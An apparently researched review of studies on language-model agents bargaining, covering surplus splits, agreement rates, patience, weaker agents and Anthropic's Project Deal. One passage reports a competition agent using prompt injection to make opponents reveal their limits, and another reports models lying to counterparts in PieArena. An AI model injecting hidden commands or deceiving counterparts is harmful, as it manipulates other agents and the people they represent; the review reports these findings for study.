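In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a seller could make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it at $60. They negotiated the number of units to trade and the total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. The buyer made the first offer in half of the negotiations, and the seller made it in the other half.

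The study covers nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and 9,840 negotiations. Its headline results come from 2,160 of these, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the largest possible surplus before the cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while rational players would have needed 1.25. After the cost of delay, only 66.2% of the surplus was left.

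Who made the first offer had almost no effect on the split. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they made it and 52.8% when the seller did, although both agents read in the prompt that the proposer gets the larger share. Speaking first is therefore less likely to explain the sellers' advantage in the tournament, but the two settings differ too much to rule it out.

The first payment proposed still predicted the final payment. Among negotiations with the same level of demand and in which the same side opened, the correlation between the two was between 0.48 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect prediction. Both findings can be true because an opening can favour whoever makes it only if it is ambitious, and many are not. The correlation may also be partly due to agents that open hard continuing to bargain hard.

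Patience had a much larger effect. Each prompt stated both sides' discount factors (a higher factor means more patience). In Rubinstein's bargaining theory, the more patient side should get more. Liang and Xu compared the agents with a version of that theory in which only the buyer knows the demand.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share in the experiment | Average rounds |
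|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 51.5% | 3.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51.3% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40.2% | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 70.9% | 2.82 |

The agents' splits shifted in the direction the theory predicts, but by much less. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share, but the share did not change. Even a buyer that lost 60% of its profit with each round kept 40% of the surplus. When one side was extremely patient, the splits were about 60/40 or 70/30, while the theory predicts close to 90/10.

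Liang and Xu call prompted patience the strongest driver of the split, and report that it accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. But their analysis compares patience with only three other factors (the level of demand, who proposed first, and whether the model was a provider's best, middle or baseline one), and the four together explain about 15% of the variation. The analysis leaves out the provider, although the average buyer's share in self-play differed as much between providers as between levels of patience. It was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models.

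When the best models from different providers negotiated with each other, patience affected the split more than which model bought and which sold. The buyer's share averaged 80.6% when the buyer was the patient side and 46.1% when the seller was. Swapping the two models' roles changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points.

### Choosing how patient an agent should act

A person's patience in bargaining depends on their circumstances, but someone who sends an agent can write any number into the prompt, including one that misstates how much they lose from delay. Liang and Xu tested whether this would benefit the owner. They gave the owner's agent a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and calculated the results using the owner's true loss from delay. The other side's agent always had 0.9.

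For sellers, the results fit the theory fairly well. If the owner's true discount factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average when told the truth. If it was 0.7, seven of the nine did better when told it was 0.9. Buyers were less predictable. With a true factor of 0.9, five of the nine models earned more when the prompt made them less patient than their owners. GPT-5-mini gained $234 per negotiation when told the factor was 0.7, and GPT-4o-mini gained $278.

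The patience table suggests a reason. Buyers with a factor of 0.7 got the same share as those with 0.9 but agreed sooner, so their owners lost less to delay.

The gains are probably somewhat overestimated, because the researchers picked the best of three settings and measured its advantage on the same data. They also gave both agents both patience numbers. In a real negotiation, the other side might not learn how patient an agent has been prompted to be, or might not believe it.

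The three providers stayed in the same order when the researchers removed discounting from the prompts, though the agents then took about four rounds to agree. The order also held when the agents could exchange only numbers, although some individual models' shares changed. GPT-5-mini's buyers, for instance, went from 41.9% of the surplus to 51.3%. The differences between providers therefore don't depend on persuasive language, even if language affects their size.

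### Deals that lose money

In the other 200 listings of the Bergemann tournament, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the right outcome was no deal. Suppose the seller needs at least 60 and the buyer will pay at most 50. A sale at 45 gives the buyer 5 and costs the seller 15. Unlike the earlier sale at 105, this one reduces the total value, because the item goes to the party who values it less.

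Agents rarely made such deals, except when o3 was the buyer.

| Seller facing o3 | Share of negotiations in which the seller sold at a loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 9.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% |
| o3 | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1's 11.5% amounts to 23 sales out of 200. Its average across all five buyers was 2.3%, so it never sold at a loss to the other four. Both Gemini models likewise sold at a loss only to o3 in these listings. Tests without o3 would have shown no loss-making sales by any of the three. As a buyer, o3 made a loss in only 0.1% of these negotiations.

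Bergemann and colleagues attribute the losses to pressure from a stronger bargainer. That fits the pattern, but they did not test which of o3's tactics worked. These sales are better evidence of exploitation than any of the unequal splits, since the sellers would have been better off walking away and had been instructed to do so. Yet the sales would raise the agreement rate for the pair of o3 and GPT-4.1 if an evaluator pooled all 600 listings.

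Loss-making deals can also happen without a stronger opponent. In Liang and Xu's self-play negotiations, one side lost money in 19.2% of the baseline models' deals, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the best models. Most of these loss-making deals came from the two models that do not reason before they answer, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, whose rates were 36.2% and 20.0%. The third baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, does reason, and its rate was 2.9%.

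These losses look like calculation errors. In 109 of 138 cases the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn, and in the rest the seller charged less than its costs. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units, reasoning that this "allows for a small profit margin". At a retail price of $60, the buyer would only have broken even by selling every unit, and its expected loss was $239. One seller proposed $900 for goods that cost $1,350 to make and told the buyer that the price covered its costs.

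These agents failed a harder check than the one in the tournament. A buyer had to estimate revenue under uncertain demand, whereas GPT-4.1 only had to compare a price with a limit stated in its instructions. A calculator that blocks unprofitable contracts would prevent both kinds of loss, but it would not help a buyer that keeps 11.6% of the surplus, because that deal is still profitable.

### Does the more capable model take more?

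The two studies seem to disagree on how well a model's capability predicts who gets the surplus. In the tournament, o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro came first and second in both roles. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider is a better predictor than its capability.

In both studies, when the two models came from the same provider, the stronger one took more than half on average. In the tournament, Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 67% against Gemini-2.5-Flash across the two roles, and o3 averaged 68% against GPT-4.1. In Liang and Xu's study, GPT-5.2 took 52.3% when buying from the smaller GPT-5-mini and 64.8% when selling to it, an average of 59%. Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which agents traded employees' real belongings, also suggests that stronger models get better deals.

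The disagreement is about models from different providers. Liang and Xu paired each provider's best model with the other two. Their results and the self-play results together give the buyer's share for every pairing.

| Buyer | Buying from GPT-5.2 | Buying from Gemini-3-Pro | Buying from Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

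Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest of the three models because it had the highest average share against the other two, both as buyer and as seller. Its first offers typically claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus. As a buyer, it also conceded much less when it was the patient side, whereas Qwen3-Max conceded about the same amount whether or not it was the patient side.

But the averages for buyers compare the models against different opponents. Gemini's include purchases from Qwen3-Max, by far the softest seller, while Qwen's do not. Against the same seller, Qwen3-Max got the largest share as a buyer in all three columns. Its 91.4% in self-play reflects both its toughness as a buyer and its softness as a seller, and a reader can't separate the two effects from that number alone. Its toughness as a buyer also delayed agreement. Gemini-3-Pro and a Qwen buyer needed 4.7 rounds to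 agree, and the delay consumed nearly half of the possible surplus.

This is good evidence that a model can be strong in one role and weak in the other, but weaker evidence for Liang and Xu's claim that a provider's style can override capability. All three models were their providers' best, and the study has no case of a less capable model from one provider beating a more capable one from another. Averaged over both roles, the gaps were also fairly small. Gemini-3-Pro took 56% against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen3-Max, and GPT-5.2 took 54% against Qwen3-Max.

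Every model in the tournament faced the same opponents over the same goods, so the results can be used to rank those five as bargainers. The tournament had no separate measure of capability, so calling o3 more capable because it took more would be circular. Liang and Xu changed patience and the order of moves while holding the model fixed, so they can say what those factors cause. But their provider averages come from self-play, which can't show which model would win against another. Self-play splits also change with the setting. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which appears in both studies, kept 30% as a buyer against itself in the tournament and 44% in the supply contract.

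### PieArena

In a third study, *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate cases adapted from business-school courses. Every model met every other in both roles, and the researchers balanced which side spoke first. In one case, a homeowner who urgently needs storm debris cleared negotiates a single price with a contractor. Two others involve several terms, such as salary, start date and location in a job offer.

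| Model | Surplus share on price | Agreement rate on price | Rank with several terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1% | 98.6% | 3 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 55.7% | 98.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% | 88.2% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.7% | 92.4% | 1 |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 36.0% | 77.1% | 12 |

As with o3 in the tournament, the model that took the largest share on price also had one of the highest agreement rates. But the newer GPT-5.2 took 12 points less than GPT-5 and closed fewer deals. GPT-5.2 calculated payoffs correctly in every case the researchers checked, so it was not worse at arithmetic. GPT-4.1 calculated them correctly only 5% of the time and still took 52% on price. Claude Opus 4.5 was near the bottom on price and at the top when there were several terms to trade, although the leading models there were too close to rank with confidence.

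This is the clearest evidence that a better model does not always get better terms. Large differences in general ability probably matter, as the comparisons between models from the same provider suggest. Among strong models, though, a newer version or better arithmetic does not guarantee a larger share, and skill at haggling over a price may not carry over to other kinds of deal.

Zhu and colleagues also checked the transcripts for lies. Most models lied more often when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a lie rate of 50% in price-only negotiations and 23% in those with several terms. Models that lied more than their opponents took slightly more of the surplus. A lie rate 100 percentage points higher than the opponent's would increase a model's share by an estimated 3 points or so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest lie rate but got only 41.7% of the surplus in price-only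 negotiations.

People did not do much better than most of the models. At the end of a negotiation course, MBA students sold a property to GPT-5, which took 60.3% of the surplus on average. The students always played the seller, so this result doesn't separate the effect of skill from the effect of role. In a job negotiation with seven terms, the students played both roles and had just been coached on that type of case. They took 53.8%, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

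## How readiness to agree gives value away

A hard bargainer gets a large share only if the other side accepts the terms. An agent that accepts readily may close more deals, but on worse terms, and its owner's total gain depends on both. Over a set of negotiations in which a deal could benefit both sides,

surplus captured = agreement rate × average surplus share in the agent's deals

where a failed negotiation counts as zero. A softer style pays if the extra deals make up for the worse terms. Suppose an agent reaches a deal in 60% of its negotiations and gets half of the surplus each time, so that it captures 30%. If a softer style raised its agreement rate to 80%, it could accept as little as 37.5% in each deal and lose nothing overall. But an agent that already agrees 98% of the time has almost no deals left to win. Even if its agreement rate rose to 100%, a fall in its share from 50%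 to 49% would cancel the gain.

### Near-universal agreement on different terms

Recent models are often close to that ceiling. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) introduced a test called TERMS-Bench and ran 13 models through 1,800 price negotiations each. The other side was a program with a hidden reservation price, level of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A language model phrased the program's moves but did not influence them. Every model faced the same cases, and the researchers knew the hidden values, so they could trace differences in the results to the models. The table covers the 1,200 cases in which a deal could benefit both sides.

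| Agent | Agreement rate | Surplus share in its deals | Surplus captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Simple rule, concedes 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Simple rule, concedes 1% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 27.3% |

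Doubao had the highest agreement rate and the second-lowest surplus. In a hundred negotiations over a price between 60 and 100, where the total surplus is 4,000, Doubao would capture about 2,090 and Claude Opus 4.6 would capture about 2,780. An agent that got Claude's terms could fail to agree in a quarter of its negotiations and still capture about as much as Doubao.

The last two rows are fixed rules that move each offer a set fraction of the way to the reservation price. The 30% rule matched Doubao's agreement rate without any analysis of the other side, so an agreement rate near 100% in this test is little evidence of negotiating skill. Conceding slowly didn't help by itself either, since the 1% rule did worse on both measures.

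Doubao was not exploited here, since its deals were close to an even split. By that standard, Claude took a large share. The test also made holding out low-risk, because the program never walked away from an offer it could profitably accept. A real counterpart might leave out of irritation or find another seller.

In the 600 cases where no price could benefit both sides, 12 of the 13 models, including Doubao, never made a deal. Zhang and colleagues found that Doubao compromised quickly when a deal was possible but kept to its limit when none was. GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible, but sometimes made offers beyond its own limit when none was. Conceding quickly within the profitable range and failing to respect a limit therefore seem to be separate weaknesses.

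### Giving ground to friendly words

TERMS-Bench also shows one way models lose value. Some versions of the program sent messages whose tone gave clues to its real stance, while others sent messages with little information. A skilled negotiator should do at least as well with the clues as without them, but all 13 models did worse with them. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically significant for nine of the models.

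Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' reactions to tone. Warm messages led them to concede too much, and pressure made them play erratically. All 11 models that also negotiated over real Amazon products showed a smaller effect there, probably because they could rely on a known market price.

Better information about the other side did not reliably help. Some models received an exact calculation of how likely each hidden type was, given the moves so far. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap between its result and the best achievable one, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the calculation than without it.

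### Offering more than the other side needs

An agent can also give value away in its own proposals. The simplest test is the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to split a sum. In theory the proposer can claim almost all of it, but human responders often refuse low offers, and human proposers typically offer 40 to 50%.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models what they would offer and, separately, the minimum they would accept. The sums ranged from $10 to $10,000. Depending on the prompt, the model played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was a person or another AI.

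| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Two models gave away more than half on average. Their written reasons mostly concerned the risk of refusal. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 out of $10 and offer $9 to an AI, to maximize the person's chance of getting something.

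This reasoning leaves out how much the proposer gives up for the extra safety. An offer of 68% leaves the proposer 32%, even if the responder is certain to accept. An even split leaves 50%, so it is the better offer unless the responder would refuse it more than 36% of the time. On average, each of the six models demanded less than half for itself.

The averages combine offers that varied widely between prompts. Llama 3.3 70B offered an estimated 92% or so of a $10 pie when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a person. Most of the models also offered a smaller share as the sum grew. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how a model will bargain for a particular owner.

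Araujo and Uhlig also calculate how much of the best achievable payoff each model gave up, and the losses are often very large. But this measure counts offers that are too low as well as too high. DeepSeek lost 100% when it advised a person facing an AI, because its offers were below the minimum that the researchers assumed the AI would accept. They took that minimum from DeepSeek's own answers. The clearest evidence of excessive generosity is the average offers above half, which come from two small models that run on a laptop.

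### Refusals that raise the total

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, found that agents who refused offers in a three-player trading game did not waste joint gains. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1 per chip. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as three red chips for two green ones, until each had made three proposals.

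The researchers ran the game with 216 people and repeated it from the same starting positions with language models and with *Bayesian agents*. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game. They estimated the other players' values from what those players accepted and refused, then proposed the swap with the highest expected profit for themselves.

The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the others often refused. Their groups still achieved 74 to 80% of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, groups of people achieved 59% and groups of GPT-4o agents 62%.

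People and GPT-4o therefore did about equally well, but they traded differently. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for, which several of them described as fair. The language models tended to offer more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one. Such a swap can be fair, for example if the five chips are worth 10 cents each and the one is worth 50. But the models' proposals lost money for the proposer more often than people's did. Other copies of the model usually accepted, and early trades often used up chips that an agent could have exchanged later on better terms.

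Each group contained only one kind of player. When a GPT-4o agent gave away too much, another GPT-4o agent received it, so the group's total couldn't show the conceding agent's loss. In a mixed group, the gains would probably have gone to whoever conceded least. Qian and colleagues warn of this risk but did not test it. Both language models they used date from 2024.

Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations also suggest that settling early can waste value. The providers' best models took 3.25 rounds on average and realised 98.9% of the possible surplus, before the cost of delay. The baseline models agreed sooner, after 2.75 rounds, and realised 91.0%. The parties had to find the right quantity as well as a price, so rejecting a proposal could lead to a contract with a larger surplus, not just a different division of it.

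### When warmth pays

Agreement was much less certain in a competition that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran in 2025, and a friendly style could help more. Participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which met one another in a round-robin tournament. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 120,000 of the negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000 (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). Every agent in the analysis ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the instructions. Another model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, which includes friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, which includes assertiveness and self-interest.

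| | Warmer instructions | More dominant instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | Higher | No significant effect |
| Own gain, once there was a deal | Lower | Higher |
| Joint gain, once there was a deal | No significant effect | Lower |

These results are for the earlier analysis, and the first two rows show the trade-off. In negotiations over several terms, such as a lease or a job offer, warm agents earned more overall because the extra deals outweighed the worse terms. The agent with the best overall record reached a deal in only 81% of its negotiations, which was among the highest rates in the competition. Because so many negotiations ended without a deal, it was worth conceding a lot to reach an extra one. On TERMS-Bench, where most models agree in at least 97% of feasible cases, the same generosity would mostly be a loss.

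Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, so warm instructions may have differed from cold ones in other ways that helped the agents. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's account that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly it is treated. An agent in a strong position may then have little reason to be pleasant, since its opponent has strong reasons to agree anyway.

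Some agents exploited a different kind of readiness, the tendency of language models to follow instructions. The one that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, the technique of slipping instructions into text that a model reads. Commands hidden in its messages made opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer, and it then asked "how am I supposed to do that?" whenever they proposed anything worse than that. Its opponents rated the experience badly, and it ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left.

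However, an agent can do well out of a deal and still leave the other side pleased. The agent with the best overall record, which prepared in detail before each negotiation, claimed more value than 93% of its competitors, and its opponents' ratings put it in the 97th percentile. Low ratings are therefore not a dependable warning, and asking agents whether they are satisfied will not reveal how they divided the surplus.

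### Do accommodating agents really agree more?

In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu compared language models with people in negotiations between a supplier and a retailer. The models were more inclined to agree, which made the supply chain more efficient, but the researchers say it could also make the division of gains less equal. In *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (2026), a summary of the study, they explain that the models take the short-sighted view that "any agreement is better than no agreement".

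That rule is sound in the final round, provided that the deal is profitable. In earlier rounds, it relies on the wrong comparison, because refusing an offer seldom ends the talks. For example, a buyer whose limit is 100 gains 5 by accepting a price of 95. If refusing carries a 10% risk of losing the deal but otherwise brings the price down to 85, the buyer's expected gain from refusing is 13.5.

Kirshner and colleagues also found that suppliers could do better when agents falsely believed their own costs were higher, though retailers and the supply chain as a whole did worse. The false belief probably changes the price at which an agent is willing to settle, but leaves it just as ready to settle once it is offered that price.

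In other results, accommodating agents got a smaller share without closing more deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' buyer-and-seller tournament, Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded the fastest of the buyers, closed the fewest deals, and captured only 21.0% of the available surplus, compared with 46.3% for o3. On TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini got the worst terms of any model and had by far the lowest agreement rate.

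Part of the explanation may be that "accommodating" covers several habits. An agent like Flash, which concedes quickly but also walks away early, can get worse terms and still lose deals. Some models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma show a different habit, passive compliance, in which they continue to cooperate after their partner has defected. The trade-off holds for warm agents in the MIT competition but not for every soft bargainer.

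### How training can produce the habit

One suspected cause is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a stage of training in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer polite and cooperative answers, and a model may carry that manner into a negotiation. Kirshner and colleagues, Araujo and Uhlig, and Qian and colleagues all offer some version of this explanation, but none of them compared a model before and after such training. This training also can't fully explain the behavior. The same Llama model offered 92% under one prompt and 20% under another, so a change of prompt easily overrode whatever its training had instilled.

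Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself. They then practised bargaining against GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning made the moves from their higher-scoring attempts more likely. After each stage, the researchers tested the models on 400 listings where a deal could benefit both sides and 400 where it could not.

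Imitation raised the surplus share in all eight conditions and roughly doubled it in most, but it lowered the agreement rate in six. Reinforcement learning then largely undid both changes. The agreement rate changed most when the larger model was the seller. These are its results in that role against GPT-4.1.

| Stage | Agreement rate | Surplus share in its deals | Surplus captured |
|---|---|---|---|
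| Before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 51–68% | 25–34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 40% |

The middle row is a range because sellers' shares varied across price bands. Even at the top of that range, the seller that held out for better terms captured less in total than the one that settled for 40%. Using reinforcement learning to restore the deals was therefore the right choice here.

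The smaller model showed the reverse as a buyer. Imitation raised its agreement rate from 53.5% to 69.8% and its share from 22.4% to 40.8%, so it captured about 28% of the available surplus. Learning to negotiate coherently seems to have improved both. After reinforcement learning its share fell to 20.4%, so it would have captured less than that 28% even if it had closed every deal.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. A deal earned points equal to the model's share of the surplus and walking away earned none, so the reward favoured closing a deal. But when a deal is possible, the average of those points over many negotiations is exactly the average share of the surplus captured, which is a sensible thing to maximise. This reward alone shouldn't have led the smaller buyer to accept terms that lowered its average. Other parts of the scoring may have contributed, since up to 1.5 of the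 2.5 available points were for well-formed commands and consistent offers. Or the training may have failed to find the better strategy.

Their explanation is more convincing where no deal could benefit both sides. A loss-making deal scored zero for surplus share, the same as walking away, so the reward did not directly discourage such deals. Imitation had cut the smaller model's loss-making sales in these cases from 4.0% to 0.5% against GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning brought them back to 4.0%, and against o3-mini, an opponent the model had not trained with, they rose to 6.5%. The larger model stayed at or below 0.25% throughout. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for such deals and training against a wider range of opponents, but have not yet tested either.

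## Unequal agents in a real marketplace

In most experiments on bargaining between language models, the researchers assign each side's limits and nobody owns the goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also ran parallel versions in which some employees had a weaker agent than others and did not know it.

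### How the market worked

In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into that agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents traded on Slack, taking turns in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The volunteers could not step in once trading began.

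Four markets ran at the same time with the same people. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning that people afterwards handed over the goods and paid for them. Anthropic did not reveal which market was real until participants had answered a survey about all four.

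The agents in the real market closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The evidence on inequality comes from the mixed markets, which were simulations, so nobody lost money to a stronger agent. But the participants didn't know these markets were simulations when they gave their agents instructions.

### What the stronger model was worth

Anthropic assigned Haiku at random, so differences between the people or their belongings are unlikely to explain the results. Many participants also had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results with each model. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference.

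| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received as seller, same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer, same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |

The two price estimates use 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, so each item's price could be compared across markets. For example, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku.

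Differences of about $2.50 are 20 to 22% of the median price of $12 and 12 to 13% of the mean price of $20.05. The comparison with the median slightly overstates the differences, because a few expensive items like the ruby can raise an average difference in dollars without affecting the median. Opus agents got these better terms while also making two more deals, a large increase given that participants averaged about 5.7 deals per market.

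The two price effects almost cancel out when both sides have the same model. On these estimates, an item sold between two Opus agents costs only 23 cents more than the same item sold between two Haiku agents. The average price in a market would therefore barely reflect the advantage of a better agent, which appears only when the two sides have different models.

Average prices were $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. This gap of $5.55, or 30%, is weaker evidence than a same-item comparison because the two groups of deals involved different items, and Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive ones. When Anthropic compared prices for the same item, Haiku buyers paid $2.45 more than Opus buyers, less than half of the raw gap. Some of the remainder could be real if Opus sellers did especially well against Haiku buyers, since the same-item estimate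 assumes that the buyer's model has the same effect on price whichever model is selling.

Even the same-item estimates cover only deals that the agents completed, and the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Finding a buyer who values the item more helps the owner as much as haggling well does, but it takes nothing from the buyer.

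### Why the losers did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. People were more satisfied with the deals that Opus made for them, by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but chance could easily explain that difference.

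The survey also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, this difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level, which would have required at least 20 to prefer the same model. The rankings are consistent with either no preference or a modest preference for Opus.

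Participants did not know which model had represented them, but that can't fully explain why they missed the difference, because the survey showed them their results from all four markets. Anthropic did not design the experiment to find out why. One likely reason is that most people care less about a few dollars than about whether they got what they wanted. Another is that owners know only their own price limits. A seller who would accept $10 and receives $14 knows they gained $4, but not that the buyer would have paid $30. The fairness scale may also have hidden some discontent, because ratings on either side of the midpoint cancel out in an average.

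Most participants in the project said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Satisfaction surveys like this can show whether people feel they gained, but not how the gains were divided. Judged by the survey alone, Opus and Haiku served their owners about equally well. Measuring how the gains were divided requires prices for comparable items and, ideally, the most each buyer would pay and the least each seller would accept.

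### Disadvantage without proof of exploitation

The participants were volunteers from a single AI company who traded cheap belongings with colleagues. One of them told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". People may care more about the terms and check them more closely when more money is involved. Companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

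The experiment also can't show how each surplus was divided, because the limits people state in a short interview may not be their real ones. The same price gap can mean a large or small change in the split, depending on those limits. Suppose an item sells for $12 between a seller who would accept $8 and a buyer who would pay $16. Raising the price by $2.68 increases the seller's share of the surplus from 50% to 84%. If the seller would have given the item away and the buyer would have paid $24, the same increase raises the seller's share from 50% to only 61%.

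The price gaps don't prove exploitation either. Nobody was desperate for a used bike, and the owners of Opus agents had not chosen to face weaker opponents. If exploitation means departing from a competitive price, proving it requires knowing that price, which for a broken folding bike might be closer to $38 than to $65. The best argument that the advantage was unfair is that the Haiku owners had not agreed to a weaker agent and could not tell that they had one. That is a reason to tell people which model represents them, however hard one thinks an agent should press its advantage for its client.

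### Weaker agents in consumer deals

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated purchases of real consumer products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. To find out what a weaker agent costs its owner, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 bargain with a copy of itself, then replaced one side with a weaker model. The table covers 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing.

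| Weaker model | Change in price when it buys | Change in price when it sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1% | −14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.1% | −7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.1% | −6.9% |

Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe the last column as a loss of profit, but the percentages are changes in the price paid. The percentage loss of profit must be larger. A merchant who buys an item for $80 and sells it for $100 makes $20. If the price falls by 14%, the profit falls to $6, a loss of 70%. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect sales of homes rather than cheaper items such as laptops.

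A weak agent cost sellers much more than it cost buyers here, whereas in Project Deal the two effects were nearly equal. The published retail price probably explains the difference. Buyers' agents could see that price and seldom paid much more, but they could talk a seller's agent down a long way towards the seller's cost. Second-hand goods have no such reference point, so a weak buyer has less protection.

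That protection sometimes failed. When buyers had budgets 20% above the retail price, several models paid more than retail. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget, the buyer revealed it despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller based its next offer on that figure. Larger budgets also made buyers' agents settle sooner. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the least favourable budget level than at the most favourable one. An owner who truthfully gives an agent a high spending limit may therefore pay more. In one of Project Deal's markets, a buyer's agent opened its search for a bike by saying it had up to $100 to spend.

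Charging someone more than the public retail price because they revealed they could afford it is closer to exploitation than most of the gaps in Project Deal. The retail price roughly indicates what a competitive market would charge, so it provides a standard for judging the deal that was missing in the case of the broken bike.

A high agreement rate did not guarantee a high profit. The weaker sellers, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, closed more deals than average at every budget level, but GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

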